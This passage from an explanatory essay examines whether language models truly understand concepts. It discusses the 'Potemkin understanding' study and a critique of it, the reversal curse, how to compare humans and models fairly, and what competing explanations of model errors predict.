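Even if a model is shown to have the knowledge, it may be unable to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models learned the structure of an unfamiliar set of relations from a prompt but did poorly on tasks that required them to use it, even with worked examples.

### Potemkin understanding

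Critics can argue that success may not show understanding either. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from how exams work for people. A few questions are usually enough to test whether someone understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the error.

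They put this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept sorts every relevant example into valid or invalid. Let *c* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which the following holds:

if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*

A person who gets all the keystone questions right must therefore understand the concept. This does not follow for a language model, because its interpretation may lie outside *H*. If the model answers the keystone questions correctly but gets others wrong, it has "potemkin understanding", named after fake villages with only façades. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

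The researchers used definitions as the keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Wrong answers overall | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 28% | DeepSeek-R1, 24% | Qwen2-VL, 33% |
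| Write an example | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 23% | Qwen2-VL, 62% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 40% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29% | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL, 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report 55% for the first task because they doubled the raw error rate so that guessing would count as 100%. A critical post on LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, suggests that the doubling exaggerates the problem. But it also halves the rates for the other two tasks, which the researchers had not doubled.

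Another test checked whether models were consistent. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini did so in less than 2%. The average across all models tested was 11%.

The LessWrong post makes a more serious criticism, that the study has no human scores. Students often memorise a definition without being able to apply it, so a correct definition may not show understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people make them. When they also required correct answers to some classification questions, the models did only slightly better on further questions, which partly answers the criticism.

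One of the paper's examples shows why human scores matter. Claude wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, which is correct, and then disagreed with this answer when grading it. Many people who know what a cousin is would also miscount the generations.

The argument also infers misunderstanding from failure, although it might seem to replace that inference. It treats a correct definition as weak evidence of understanding, but a wrong application as strong evidence of misunderstanding. A model could apply a concept wrongly because of the format, or because it had to pick a rhyming word before it could check the line. The contradictions are better evidence because identifying them requires no outside standard, but they could also be slips. The study does establish that a model's correct explanation of a concept is a poor guide to how well the model will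 use that concept. Marcus had made the same complaint about ChatGPT and the chess queen.

The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses these results alongside the "reversal curse". Models trained on a statement of the form "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. They may name a celebrity's parent correctly but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. A stored record of two people and their relationship should let a model identify either person from the other, so this pattern is more informative than scattered mistakes. The survey concludes that the understanding models show in use is real but uneven.

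### What a fair comparison with people requires

Premise 2 depends on how often people with a world model would fail the same test, so researchers need to measure that rate under comparable conditions. Firestone recommends giving machines the limits that people face, giving people the limits that machines face, or adapting the task to each. For example, if a machine sees only still frames from a video, people should see the same frames.

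To compare people and models fairly, researchers also have to give them matching instructions. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

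In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark. Some models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still give this answer in a version where the mother is dead. In both cases, a familiar question seems to trigger a familiar answer before the person or model checks the details.

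The people in a comparison also need a reason to pay attention, and the human control for the car wash question may not have given them one. Finally, the questions should not all be ones that models, or people, are already known to fail. A researcher could just as easily collect questions that people fail and models pass, and the scores would not show which of the two has a world model.

### What each view predicts

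If the test conditions are fair, the competing explanations of the mistakes lead to different expectations. The table gives a simple form of each explanation, although they could be combined. "Gaps in text" means the model has a sound scheme of kinds and properties, but some entries are missing or wrong. "Unsuitable tests" means the model has the knowledge but the test hides it. "Partial model" means the model has a real but limited world model, along with shortcuts that sometimes override it.

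| Change | No world model | Gaps in text | Unsuitable tests | Partial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations of familiar objects | Frequent errors, even when the model describes each object correctly | Errors only where a needed fact is rare in text | Few errors if the question is clear and the model has room to reason | Errors where a strong cue points to the wrong answer |
| Renamed problems with all the rules stated | A large and lasting drop in scores | Little change | A drop that shrinks with more time to reason | A drop that depends on how much the model relied on shortcuts |
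| Larger models with the same data | Progress on familiar questions, little on unfamiliar ones | Progress where text contains indirect clues, none where it contains nothing | Progress, most of all on demanding formats | Progress on more kinds of situation, with some shortcuts remaining |
| Added images | Better recognition of familiar scenes, little gain on new inferences | Fewer errors about visible properties, such as colour and position | Little change on questions in words | Gains mainly in spatial situations |
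| Reminders of the goal | Gains only where the reminder hints at the answer, with new errors where the hint misleads | Little gain unless the reminder states the missing fact | Large gains without new errors | Gains where the reminder weakens a shortcut |
| Internal interventions | No object or situation to edit, only associations between words | Correcting one entry also corrects the answers that depend on it | The right information is present even when the answer is wrong, and strengthening it corrects the answer | Edits work in some situations and fail where shortcuts take over |
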